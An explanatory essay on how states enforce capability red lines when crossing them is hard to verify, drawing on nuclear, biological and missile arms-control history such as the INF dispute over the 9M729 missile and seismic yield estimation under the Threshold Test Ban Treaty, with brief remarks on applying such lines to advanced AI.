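# Enforcing capability red lines when the threshold is hard to verify

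## What a capability red line is and what enforcing it requires

In international politics, a red line is a limit that one state (the enforcer) declares for another (the target), with a warning that crossing it will bring punishment or an attempt to disable whatever lies beyond it. According to Wittner's *Whose Red Lines?*, the phrase seems to have entered diplomatic use in the 1970s as an offshoot of the much older "line in the sand". Examples in DW's *Political 'red lines'* include Xi Jinping's warning to Taiwan against formally declaring independence and Vladimir Putin's warning to Ukraine against joining NATO. Another is the line that Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu drew on a picture of a bomb at the United Nations in 2012, during the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme.

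Some red lines forbid public acts, such as declaring independence or joining an alliance. Netanyahu's was a capability red line, because it concerned how far a country had progressed towards a weapon. The capability threshold is the level of capability at which the enforcer sets such a line. Most experience with these lines comes from nuclear, chemical and missile programmes, though recent proposals would extend them to advanced artificial intelligence.

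*Crossing the Red Line*, by Robinson, Diehl and Pack, treats red lines as a form of coercive diplomacy in which statements name certain actions and threaten a response to them, and so distinguish compliance from noncompliance. This definition assumes that someone can tell the two apart, which is often not true for a capability.

A red line can limit what a state possesses, what it uses or what it intends. In the late 1970s, the United States set limits on possession when it issued three ultimatums to prevent Taiwan from enriching uranium and reprocessing plutonium, the two routes to bomb material. President Obama's warning to the Syrian government was against using chemical weapons. A limit on intent would forbid a plan or decision, such as a decision to turn a civilian nuclear programme into a military one. Use leaves the most evidence and intent the least. A chemical attack leaves victims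 and residue. A weapons programme leaves buildings and materials, but many of these have an innocent explanation. A decision may leave only a few documents, and the government can reverse it the next day. Enforcers who care about intent therefore tend to rely on conduct that suggests it, such as deliberately hiding nuclear work.

Evidence is best once a weapon has been used, but with nuclear weapons the damage would already have happened. An earlier line is hard to place because, as Robinson and colleagues point out, nearly all nuclear activities can pass as civilian, except late ones such as making plutonium metal. By that stage a state has nearly everything it needs for a bomb, but an earlier line, say at the production of highly enriched uranium, may catch a state that is not seeking one. For chemical weapons, Robinson and colleagues see no useful early stage, because ordinary industry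 uses the same ingredients and most of the work lies in making the chemicals. They suggest that this is why chemical red lines usually concern use.

### Deterrence, compellence, denial and punishment

Much of the vocabulary for threats comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he distinguished deterrence, a threat intended to keep an adversary from starting something, from compellence, a threat intended to make an adversary do something. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, gives the everyday example of deterrence by a burglar alarm sign, which the householder puts up and then waits. Her example of compellence is the Suez crisis of 1956, in which President Eisenhower used economic and diplomatic threats to make Britain, France and Israel halt a military operation they had already begun in Egypt.

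A deterring state makes its threat and then waits, indefinitely if need be, to see whether its rival acts. A compelling state has to act first and set a deadline, because otherwise the rival can put off compliance forever. It also has to specify how much it wants. Schelling observed that "Stop where you are" is a simple demand, whereas "Go back" raises the question of how far. Biddle reports that Alexander Downes, reviewing five empirical studies, put the success rate of compellence at about 35 per cent. The success rate of deterrence is harder to measure, because a target that doesn't cross the line may never have wanted to.

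The demand "do not acquire this" deters a target that lacks the capability, but a target that already has it can comply only by giving something up. If the capability is hidden, the enforcer may not know whether it is asking the target to hold back or to disarm. It may keep waiting for a violation that has already happened, without having set a deadline or specified what the target would have to dismantle.

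Uncertainty also weakens the promise that a target who complies won't be punished. Schelling noted that "One more step and I shoot" can deter only if the listener also believes "And if you stop I won't". Each day that the target visibly stays back and nobody fires confirms that promise, but when conduct is hidden, the enforcer may fire at a target that did stop. A government that expects punishment either way has little reason to hold back. Schelling made a related point about surprise attack, that an enemy who believes an attack is coming anyway has a stronger incentive to do what the threat was meant to prevent.

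Threats also differ in how they are meant to deter. Denial means making the forbidden effort fail, and punishment means imposing penalties that outweigh its gains. Biddle's example of denial is NATO's ground forces, which train to defeat a Russian attack so that Russia will not think one worth launching. The United States threatened punishment in 1992, when it raised the prospect of sanctions against Algeria for secretly building a heavy-water reactor, a type well suited to producing plutonium. Robinson and colleagues credit that threat with a major part in Algeria's decision to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them.

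For a capability red line, denial usually means wrecking the programme, by bombing or sabotage, and punishment means penalising the government, for instance with an embargo. To wreck a programme, the enforcer has to know what to hit and where it is, but to impose an embargo it only needs to know which government to blame. If the evidence turns out to be wrong, the enforcer can lift an embargo but cannot undo an air strike.

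### The five steps of enforcement

To carry out either sort of threat, an enforcer has to define the line, observe what the target is doing, judge whether the target has crossed it, decide whether to act, and respond. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, breaks treaty verification into a similar sequence of treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. The parties to a treaty agree on the wording and often exchange data and admit inspectors, but an enforcer who announces a red line alone may have none of that help. Such an enforcer probably faces at least as much doubt as Woolf describes for treaties, and that doubt enters at every step.

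1. Define. Words leave gaps, and better observation does not close them. DeSutter (2009), a former head of the US State Department's verification bureau, warned that even very intrusive inspection does little good if policymakers cannot decide whether an activity is permitted. She described a dispute over Soviet-made SS-23 missiles in other countries, which turned on who "possessed" them. Some leaders leave the gap open deliberately. In April 2021, as Wittner recounts, Putin said that Russia would itself decide in each case where its red line lay.

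2. Observe. The enforcer sees only part of what the target does, and the target has some control over which part. In the SALT II treaty of 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to withhold telemetry, the data generated during a missile's flight test, where this would impede verification. They did not specify which data verification needed. The choice of what to encrypt therefore fell, Woolf notes, to the country running the test.

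3. Judge. Analysts can narrow the ambiguities but rarely remove them, and what they conclude depends partly on what they assumed at the start. Woolf contrasts analysts who suppose that a treaty partner wants to cheat with those who suppose that it wants to comply. Many in Washington took the darker view of the Soviet Union in the 1970s and 1980s. By 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld could tell senators that a new arms treaty with Russia needed no detailed verification measures, because neither side had an interest in evading it.

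4. Decide. A finding that the target has crossed the line does not settle whether to act on it. Woolf reports that many Cold War analysts expected the United States to detect Soviet violations and then do nothing, for want of military means or political will. Leaders who hold only a probable finding have the further worry that they may be acting against a state that did nothing wrong.

5. Respond. The enforcer cannot be sure that its response will work, or that other states will support it. Robinson and colleagues stress the legal side: traditional international law allows force in self-defence against an armed attack, and a state that is developing a weapon has not attacked anyone. A target may therefore discount the threat, they argue, because carrying it out would be unlawful.

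Arms control specialists distinguish monitoring, which is collecting information about what the target is doing, from verification, which is judging from that information whether the target is within the limit. Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* draws the same distinction and places the judgement at the political level. When a US president submits a treaty to the Senate, the State Department prepares a formal assessment of verification, and the intelligence agencies are likely to supply a separate one on monitoring (The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). The difference matters in a dispute because a government can collect a great deal of information and still be unable to reach a judgement. Woolf observes that more data can even make the judgement harder if they are unreliable or do not fit what analysts already have.

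How hard the judgement is depends on what the enforcer needs to establish. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, distinguish the correctness of a state's declaration from its completeness, meaning the absence of anything undeclared. Inspectors can check correctness by going to the declared places and measuring what is there, but to confirm completeness they must rule out undeclared material and activity everywhere else. Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, concentrated in practice on declared material in declared facilities. The discovery that year of Iraq's secret weapons programme showed that this approach could miss undeclared work. South Africa, which dismantled its nuclear weapons voluntarily, gave the agency access "any time, anywhere", which allowed inspectors to reconstruct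 the programme's history. Even a willing state therefore had to grant very broad access. A capability red line nearly always raises the question of completeness, because the enforcer is worried about undeclared plants.

### False alarms and missed violations

An enforcer can raise a false alarm, when the evidence indicates a violation that did not happen, or miss a real violation because the evidence fails to show it. Woolf's remark that no treaty is "100% verifiable" concerns missed violations, which dominate American debates over ratification. For a red line backed by force, false alarms matter at least as much, because they can lead to an attack on a state that stayed within the limit.

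With the evidence fixed, an enforcer can usually reduce false alarms only by missing more violations, and vice versa. Suppose analysts summarize everything they know about a state in a suspicion score *x* from 0 to 10, and the enforcer treats any score at or above a cutoff *t* as a violation. The false alarm rate is the probability that *x* ≥ *t* for a compliant state, and the rate of missed violations is the probability that *x* < *t* for a violator. Raising *t* never increases the false alarm rate and never reduces the rate of missed violations.

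Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 100 compliant states would score 6 or more because they make odd-looking purchases or have secretive habits, and that 30 of every 100 violators would score below 6 because they hide their work well. A bar at 6 then gives 10 false alarms and 30 missed violations. An enforcer alarmed by the missed violations might lower the bar to 4. If 12 violators score below 4 and 15 compliant states score between 4 and 6, this change cuts missed violations from 30 to 12 but raises false alarms from 10 to 25.

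Moving the bar usually makes one error less likely and the other more likely, unless all the states that score between the old bar and the new one are of the same kind. To reduce both errors together, the enforcer needs evidence that better separates the two kinds of state, such as a visit that explains the odd purchases. A state that hides its work makes the two kinds harder to tell apart, so both errors become harder to avoid.

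### A border and a laboratory

These problems have little effect on the classic red lines. World Politics Review's *The Realist Prism* names Berlin during the Cold War and the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas as the most famous of recent history, and credits their success to the American troops stationed there as a tripwire. Soldiers, residents and foreign governments would all see an army invade across a border. The enforcer needs hours at most to observe and judge the violation, and once its own troops are under fire, its decision to respond is close to automatic.

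Borders do have doubtful cases. Schelling remarked that a few drunken soldiers straying over the line would hardly be enough to start a war. In his example, though, everyone can agree on what happened, and the only doubt is whether it is serious enough to warrant a response.

A laboratory team can discover that a warhead design works, or that an AI system can complete a research project unaided, without anyone outside seeing it happen. The signs that outsiders can follow, such as buildings, purchases and staff movements, may look the same the next day. The government that owns the laboratory can deny the result, and an innocent government would issue the same denial. There may also be no single moment when the line is crossed. Schelling described a child who has been told not to go in the water and who sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little, until the parent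 is calling to him not to swim out of sight. Research can advance by similarly small steps, but outsiders cannot watch it as the parent could watch the child.

Both the enforcer and the target know that the enforcer may misjudge whether the line has been crossed. A government tempted to cross may count on its violation being missed, while one that has complied may still fear a false alarm. This raises the question of whether a threat can restrain a rival under these conditions.

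## Properties that cannot be seen and the stand-ins used for them

Capability thresholds are hard to observe for several reasons, and the reason affects what kind of evidence would help. Some thresholds limit quantities that instruments can measure only with error, such as the explosive yield of an underground nuclear test, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit to 150 kilotons. Others limit performance, such as a missile's range, which the owner never has to demonstrate in full. A threshold may also concern latent capability, where a state has the parts and skills for a weapon but has not built one. Some limits depend on purpose, so the same bacteria are lawful in a vaccine factory and unlawful in a weapons plant. Better seismometers can make yield estimates more accurate, but no instrument can measure a missile flight that has not happened or detect why a laboratory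 grows anthrax.

### The range of a missile and of a bomber

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, Lebovic (2016) recalls that critics expected the Soviets to hide such missiles instead of destroying them. The treaty eventually ended over a dispute about how far one type of missile could fly.

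Under the treaty, the range of a new ballistic missile was the greatest distance to which its owner had tested it. The range of a new cruise missile was the greatest distance it could cover, in its standard design, before running out of fuel. A limit on tested distance would have been easy to evade with cruise missiles, because a tester can bring one down early or fill its tank only partway. But under the fuel-based definition, a cruise missile could violate the treaty without ever flying 500 km, and outsiders might have to estimate its range from its size, engine and fuel.

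The treaty also let its parties fire cruise missiles meant for ships or aircraft any distance from a fixed launcher on land, provided that the launcher was used only for tests and looked different from those for ground-launched missiles. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said that while developing the 9M729, Russia first fired it well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile one. Together the tests gave Russia a mobile, ground-launched missile with a forbidden range. Coats thought that Russia had probably counted on its work on permitted cruise missiles at the same site to provide cover.

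Neither set of flights on its own would have been clearly unlawful. The long ones could have belonged to a naval missile, and the short ones to a ground-launched missile within the limit. The American case therefore depended on showing that a single type of missile had made both sets of flights. The US government said it had given Russia details of the tests, but it published little of the evidence. It first accused Russia openly in 2014 and did not name the missile until late 2017. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so inspectors had no right to examine the missile.

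Russian officials said for years that they could not tell which missile the Americans meant. Once the Americans named the 9M729, the Russians acknowledged that it existed but denied that it had the alleged range. In January 2019 the Russian defence ministry displayed a launcher and a missile canister near Moscow and gave the maximum range as 480 km, slightly less than the range of the older missile it said the 9M729 was based on. American officials stayed away, arguing that nobody could establish a missile's range by looking at it.

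Russia also accused the United States of violations. It objected to the rockets that American forces used as targets in missile defence tests, and to armed drones, which it said met the definition of a ground-launched cruise missile. It also objected to a missile defence base in Romania. This complaint, too, concerned capability rather than observed use, because the base's Mk 41 launchers belong to a family that fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from warships. American officials replied that the launchers in Romania lacked the equipment to fire them.

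In December 2018 NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the American finding, and the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. The United States suspended its own obligations in February 2019 and left the treaty that August. About two weeks later it fired a Tomahawk from a land-based Mk 41 launcher, and the missile flew more than 500 km. President Putin cited the test in support of Russia's complaint.

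The treaty ended without the missile's range being publicly settled. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister told Reuters that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and a Ukrainian military source said one had flown more than 1,200 km. That distance, if correct, supports the American estimate. But the claim comes from a country at war with Russia, and Russia was free to modify the missile after 2019.

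Forty years before the INF Treaty collapsed, the negotiators of the SALT II strategic arms treaty had a similar argument over a Soviet bomber, the Tu-22M, which NATO called the Backfire. It belonged under the treaty's ceiling on long-range bombers and missiles if it could reach the United States, but not if its range limited it to use in Europe, Asia and at sea. But a bomber's range depends on its load, speed and altitude, whether a tanker refuels it on the way, and whether the crew has to fly home or can land somewhere such as Cuba. The Defense Intelligence Agency and Air Force intelligence estimated a considerably longer range for the Backfire than the CIA did.

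The Soviet Union refused to count the Backfire under the treaty, and the negotiators settled for assurances. In June 1979 Leonid Brezhnev gave President Carter a written statement that the Backfire was a medium-range bomber and that the Soviet Union would not give it the ability to strike the United States, by in-flight refuelling or in any other way. Brezhnev also promised not to raise the rate of production and confirmed that it would stay within 30 a year. Carter replied that these commitments were essential to the treaty. The promise about range was no easier to check than the range itself, but analysts could at least estimate how many aircraft left the factory, although this too caused arguments. The Reagan administration later reported that production had run slightly above 30 a year until 1984, a discrepancy small enough to raise doubts about the estimate as well as about Soviet compliance.

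### Weapons held in parts

Outsiders may know about most of the parts of a latent capability and still disagree about how close those parts are to being a weapon. In a television interview in February 2024, Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, compared the parts of a nuclear weapon to those of a car. He said Iran had made the gearbox and the engine, but that each served its own purpose.

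In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, Levite and Dalton (2026) define a nuclear threshold state as one that could acquire at least one nuclear explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. They treat this as the most advanced form of hedging, in which a state deliberately builds up relevant capabilities but holds back for the time being. They reserve "latency" for capabilities that accumulate as a by-product of peaceful or other military work, with no plan for a weapon. These definitions depend partly on intent, so two states with the same equipment can belong in different categories. Levite and Dalton estimate that Japan, which has been able to reprocess plutonium since the 1970s, could probably build nuclear weapons within months, but they find little public evidence that it plans to.

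The law does not settle where the threshold lies. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, but the treaty does not define "manufacture". Levite and Dalton argue that this gap was part of the bargain, because governments would renounce the bomb only if they could keep the means to build one in an emergency, and the negotiators understood that a state could come very close to having a weapon while complying. Levite and Dalton suggest that a state has arguably crossed the threshold once it has produced weapon components and cores of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion, even if it keeps them apart. India and Pakistan were in roughly this position in the 1990s, hours or days from an assembled weapon.

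A militarily usable nuclear weapon requires work in five areas: fissile material, warhead design and assembly, a delivery vehicle, military arrangements for keeping and using the weapon, and a policy for managing all this. Analysts mostly measure fissile material because it is the main bottleneck, requires specialised plants, and can be counted in kilograms. The IAEA uses 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium as the amount sufficient for one first-generation weapon. Breakout time, the usual measure of how close a state is to a bomb, is the time it would need to produce that amount once it decided to.

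Levite and Dalton warn that this simplification can be very misleading. One state may have plenty of uranium but no working warhead, while another has a warhead and missile ready and is waiting for uranium. No international body has a mandate to inspect the other four areas. The measure also gives little warning when a state advances on the warhead first. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), Iran had chosen by the end of 2024 to advance its weaponisation work quietly while trying to lower tensions, instead of rushing for a bomb. A tally of enriched uranium would not have revealed that decision.

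Access to the programme would still leave some doubt, because its own scientists can be wrong. Iraqi scientists appear to have promised Saddam Hussein faster progress towards a weapon than was technically feasible. Foreign experts have different biases. Most come from states with established arsenals, and they may judge a newcomer by their own country's practices decades ago, including standards of caution and reliability that the newcomer is willing to ignore.

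### Limits that depend on purpose

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Specialists call this the general purpose criterion. It lets a vaccine manufacturer grow dangerous bacteria, and because the convention has no list of forbidden agents, the ban also covers those that nobody had discovered or engineered in 1972. However, an inspector who finds a culture of anthrax cannot tell from that alone whether the state has violated the convention.

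An inspector looking for a biological weapon has to ask what an anthrax culture is for. The quantity helps, since a laboratory testing a vaccine needs far less anthrax than an army planning to spread it over a city. But a state can keep small stocks while maintaining large factories. A plant that ferments bacteria for vaccines in peacetime could produce a weapon on short notice, and its fermenters would look much the same in both uses.

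The Soviet Union, which had joined the convention, exploited this overlap by running much of its biological weapons programme through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also did genuine pharmaceutical work. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a weapons programme, but they could not be certain until President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

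States that regard their work as defensive can also come close to the limit. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built a model of a Soviet bomblet designed to spread anthrax and tested it with a harmless filling. The officials responsible held that the work was lawful because they needed to understand the threat. Some arms control specialists replied that the convention bans such devices outright. A foreign intelligence service that found the bomblet would have had a strong reason to raise the alarm, whichever side was right.

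### Counting what can be seen

Because enforcers cannot see such properties, they usually watch for a proxy, an observable feature that stands in for the property. The SALT II treaty used one. By the 1970s a single missile could carry several warheads and send each to a different target, and the treaty limited how many such missiles each side could have. A satellite could photograph a missile silo but not show how many warheads were inside. Each side could, however, follow the other's flight tests, in which the missile released its warheads one after another.

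The negotiators therefore agreed on a counting rule. If either side had flight-tested a type of missile with multiple independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them, even if that side had also tested it with a single warhead. Likewise, once a side had developed and tested a type of launcher for such missiles, every launcher of that type counted as a launcher for them. At two Soviet missile fields in Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, silos for single-warhead missiles closely resembled silos for missiles with several warheads. After long resistance, the Soviet Union agreed to count all of these silos as launchers for multiple-warhead missiles.

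A proxy misses few violators when the forbidden capability is impossible, or at least unattractive, without it. The counting rule did well on this test, since few generals would rely on multiple warheads that had never separated in flight. A proxy raises few false alarms when nobody has another reason to show the same feature. The rule did badly on this second test because it deliberately counted missiles with only one warhead as if they carried several.

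Both governments could accept those errors because the penalty for being counted was mild. A single-warhead missile that was counted took up a place under the ceiling, which its owner had agreed to in advance. If the response had been an air strike, the same rule would have been reckless. How well a proxy works therefore depends on the response it triggers as well as its two error rates. This also applies to proposals to identify dangerous AI systems by the compute used to train them, since training compute is a proxy too.

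The counting rule could also miss a missile's unused capacity. SALT II limited the number of warheads that each side could put on a missile, again based on what had been tested, but the largest Soviet missiles had room for more. Lebovic reports that critics expected the Soviets to double or even triple the capability of their land-based force by exceeding those limits.

Nuclear proxies show both kinds of error. Lebovic compares three of them as possible red lines, beginning with a nuclear test. An explosion is hard to mistake, and a test shows that the device works. The political scientist Jacques Hymans favours this standard, partly because an earlier line would treat as guilty many states that hold fissile material but do not intend to build a bomb. However, a state could enrich and hide enough uranium for several weapons before it tested one, and an attacker would then have many more targets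 to find than if it had struck the enrichment plants earlier.

Even preparations for a nuclear test are an uncertain sign that a state will build a weapon. Levite and Dalton recount that in 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union discovered that South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert, before it had produced any highly enriched uranium. Under pressure, South Africa did not test, but it later built a handful of weapons in secret. Brazil dug two shafts for nuclear explosions but never used them and never acquired a weapon. An enforcer would therefore have been wrong to treat Brazil's preparations as proof of a coming bomb, or to take reassurance from the absence of a South African test.

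A red line set at a quantity of fissile material comes earlier. In 2012 Netanyahu set his line at enough medium-enriched uranium for one bomb. Supporters argue that a state with this much material has done most of the hard work and can hide the rest. But Lebovic points out that some non-nuclear states hold large stocks of nuclear material without causing alarm. He adds that the focus on Iran's uranium enriched to 20 per cent drew attention away from its growing number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. These centrifuges could eventually supply a large arsenal, even if they made only low-enriched uranium at the time.

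The third candidate is refusal to cooperate, such as withdrawing from a treaty or restricting inspections. Some American hawks preferred it because it comes earliest. It is also the easiest to misread, because a government may refuse inspectors for reasons that have nothing to do with a weapons programme. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence agencies assumed that Iraq had kept its forbidden weapons, and the lack of access to the country made it easy to exaggerate the threat.

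### Whether tangible indicators are the right thing to watch

Lebovic objects to all these measures more generally, arguing that policymakers quarrel over tangible indicators, such as warheads, centrifuges and kilograms, when their real disagreement is about what the other state wants. During the Cold War, Americans who thought the Soviet Union was seeking to win a nuclear war found every numerical gap alarming, while those who thought it could be deterred found the same gaps tolerable, and more data could not reconcile them. The quarrel faded in the late 1980s and early 1990s, after the Soviets accepted deep cuts and intrusive inspections and American hawks revised their view of Soviet aims. Lebovic notes that the structure of the Soviet nuclear force had not changed significantly by then.

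He makes the same point with Japan and South Korea. Their nuclear infrastructure was more developed than Iran's by several measures, yet Iran faced the sanctions and threats. The United States also signed a civil nuclear agreement with India after India tested a nuclear device. The indicators do little to explain these choices, which make sense if governments judge the motive first and then look for an indicator that fits.

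This account is persuasive about how governments choose whom to threaten, but less helpful for designing the threat. Motives are harder to observe than centrifuges and can change with a new leader, and the American error over Iraq in 2003 was largely about what Saddam Hussein was trying to do. A red line also has to describe something the target can refrain from doing. A government can stop enriching uranium and let inspectors confirm it, but it has no comparable way to prove that its intentions have changed. Judgements about intent may be unavoidable in deciding which states need a red line, but the line itself still needs an indicator, even though any indicator will produce some errors.

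Lebovic's objection still shows a danger in treating the indicator as the threat. The target may keep the indicator low while its capability grows. Iran kept its stock of enriched uranium below a threshold for a time before it agreed to formal limits in late 2013, while expanding its enrichment capacity.

### How targets exploit a line

The theory of this kind of manoeuvre began with territorial disputes. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, studied how states make gains by fait accompli, taking something and leaving the other side to accept the loss or fight over it. He describes a crisis as a contest in which a defender sets red lines and a challenger looks for ways to advance without crossing them. In his case studies of the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, states tried to win by finding gaps in each other's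 red lines. He concludes that a crisis need not depend on persuading a rival that one is willing to fight. In his data on seizures of territory since 1918, two-thirds targeted a grey area, such as an island between two countries or a poorly defined stretch of border.

Altman and Miller (2017) apply the idea to nuclear programmes in *Red lines in nuclear nonproliferation*. They ask which features of a red line let a proliferator advance while limiting the punishment. In the theory, a red line can have four such weaknesses: it can be incomplete, arbitrary, imprecise or unverifiable. Each weakness is a matter of degree, and one line can have several.

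An incomplete red line lets the target reach the same goal, or come close to it, by another route. A target forbidden to produce plutonium can enrich uranium instead, and one forbidden to build a finished weapon can assemble every component and stop there. Even a complete and perfectly clear line lets the target come right up to it, which is much more dangerous when stopping just short is almost as useful as crossing.

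A line is arbitrary when the points on either side of it do not obviously differ. A nuclear explosion is visibly different from no explosion, but uranium enriched to 21 per cent differs little from uranium enriched to 19. A target can cross such a line slightly, wait, and then go a little further. Each step is too small to justify a war or a break in relations, and an enforcer who let the last one pass has trouble explaining why the next matters more. Schelling's wading child used the same tactic. According to Lebovic, Iran went from a couple of hundred centrifuges to almost 20,000 over roughly a dozen years of intermittent negotiation, and no single addition made the programme a different kind of threat. This kind of slicing is rarer than people tend to think, at least for land. Since 1918 only a few states, among them Germany in the 1930s, have taken territory from a rival in repeated small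 pieces.

An imprecise line lets the target choose a convenient reading. In 1968, while negotiating the sale of American Phantom fighters to Israel, the two sides disagreed about what Israel had meant when it promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. The American negotiator, Paul Warnke, thought that possessing a weapon was enough to introduce it. The Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, suggested that a weapon had not been introduced if nobody had tested or announced it. Brewer and Miller's *A Redline for Iran?* quotes a more recent example, the US envoy Robert Malley's warning that the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran's nuclear advances came "too close for comfort". This left similar room for interpretation because it included no quantity, activity or date that Iran could treat as the limit.

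If a line is unverifiable, the target can cross it and deny having done so. Examples include the missile dispute between the United States and Russia and secret enrichment by Iran, which acknowledged its plants at Natanz and Qom only after outsiders had found them. Hindsight does not always settle whether a state crossed a line. Two widely used datasets on nuclear proliferation, compiled by the political scientists Christopher Way and Philipp Bleek, disagree about whether Argentina, Australia, Egypt, Taiwan and Yugoslavia pursued nuclear weapons or only explored the option.

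A red line at possession of a nuclear weapon looks like the weakest of the common choices, although it is the simplest to announce. It permits everything short of assembly, and people disagree about whether separated components amount to a weapon. It is also very hard to verify, since assembly can take place in a small workshop. In the late 1960s, US intelligence judged that Israel could assemble a weapon very quickly, but American officials had no public act they could treat as crossing the line.

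A red line at nuclear testing is far easier to enforce but prevents much less. South Africa complied with the demand not to test but still built nuclear weapons. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and called the test peaceful, and the international reaction was mild compared with the response to its openly military tests in 1998. Lebovic doubts that Iran could use the same excuse, because it has invested heavily in missiles while denying any interest in nuclear weapons.

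Limits on enrichment are easier to exceed in small steps, and the case of Pakistan shows how an enforcer may respond. In September 1984 President Reagan warned Pakistan's leader, Zia ul-Haq, that enriching uranium above 5 per cent would have serious consequences for American assistance. By 1986 the head of the US arms control agency was telling the White House that Pakistan had passed the limit, but the aid continued until 1990.

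A red line can be drawn at the construction of particular plants. A large reactor or a plant for separating plutonium is either under construction or not, which makes the line less arbitrary, and it is too big to hide easily. American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s targeted reprocessing, and neither country obtained a bomb. However, a centrifuge plant is much smaller and so easier to hide, and a line that covered only reactors and reprocessing would still allow enrichment. A general ban on such plants would also apply to states like Japan that use them for civilian fuel.

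These cases suggest that weak lines contribute to failure, but they cannot show it, because an enforcer may overlook a violation for other reasons. Pakistan's 5 per cent limit was precise, and American officials had good evidence that Pakistan had exceeded it. But for most of those years the United States needed Pakistan's help to supply the Afghan fighters opposing the Soviet army, so a better-drawn line might also have failed. Histories of nonproliferation also probably overrepresent failures, because a line that no target ever tested leaves little trace in the record.

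Fixing one weakness can make another worse. An enforcer can make a line precise by setting a number, but the number is likely to be arbitrary. It can make the line more complete by moving it earlier, to the first centrifuge or the first suspicious purchase, but more innocent states will cross it. It can choose a line that is easy to verify, such as a test, but the target may already have built what it wanted by then. When a line depends on an estimate, such as the size of an explosion or the amount of uranium in a plant, the target can also exploit measurement error by staying so close to the limit that no honest analyst could be sure whether it had crossed.

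## What the evidence can show: measurement error and false alarms

A government that limits a measured quantity has to decide how to interpret a reading slightly above the limit. The United States faced this problem for more than a decade under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974. The treaty barred both countries from underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. American scientists had no access to the Soviet test sites, so they estimated yields from readings at seismic stations outside the Soviet Union.

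The choice of threshold had little to do with what seismic stations could measure. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the director of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, insisted on at least 150. Experts thought that seismic stations could monitor any of the three. Because weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the US and Soviet governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

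### From a tremor to a yield

Stations around the world easily detect a 150-kiloton explosion. To estimate its size, seismologists begin with P waves, the compression waves that pass through the body of the Earth and usually reach a distant station first. They calculate a magnitude,

m = log(A/T) + C,

where A is the height of the largest swing in the first few seconds of the record, T is the duration of one cycle, and C corrects for distance. They average this over many stations and convert the result into a yield Y, in kilotons, with a second formula,

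m = a + b log Y + c.

Here a and b come from past explosions of known yield, and c corrects for differences between test sites. Because the formula contains the logarithm of the yield, an error in magnitude multiplies the estimated yield by a factor instead of adding a fixed number of kilotons. Seismologists therefore state uncertainty as a factor. If the uncertainty is a factor of two at 95 per cent confidence, 95 of every 100 estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

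American scientists fitted the formula to their own tests in Nevada and to French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The rock beneath the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, is old and cold and transmits them well. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore produced a stronger signal than an equal explosion in Nevada, and the formula gave a larger yield for it.

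The Americans had already seen this problem in one of their own tests, Longshot, an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island in 1965. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. Surface waves largely bypass the hot rock, so they later helped seismologists estimate the size of the bias. When seismologists compared P waves with surface waves, the Nevada and Soviet explosions differed by about 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units.

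The actual values of a and b were classified, but an assumed slope shows how much the correction matters. If b is 0.8 and the right correction is 0.35, a 150-kiloton Soviet test would be estimated at about 410 kilotons with no correction and about 250 with half the correction.

### How the bias became a charge of cheating

The Air Force Technical Applications Center, which ran the American monitoring network, began reporting Soviet yields well above the 150-kiloton limit when it took effect in 1976. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claims. In 1977 the center's scientific panel agreed that the estimates needed correcting, but it recommended a correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests.

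The panel had in effect lowered the threshold for suspicion by changing the yield estimate itself, so an official who received the finished estimate could easily mistake it for the most likely yield.

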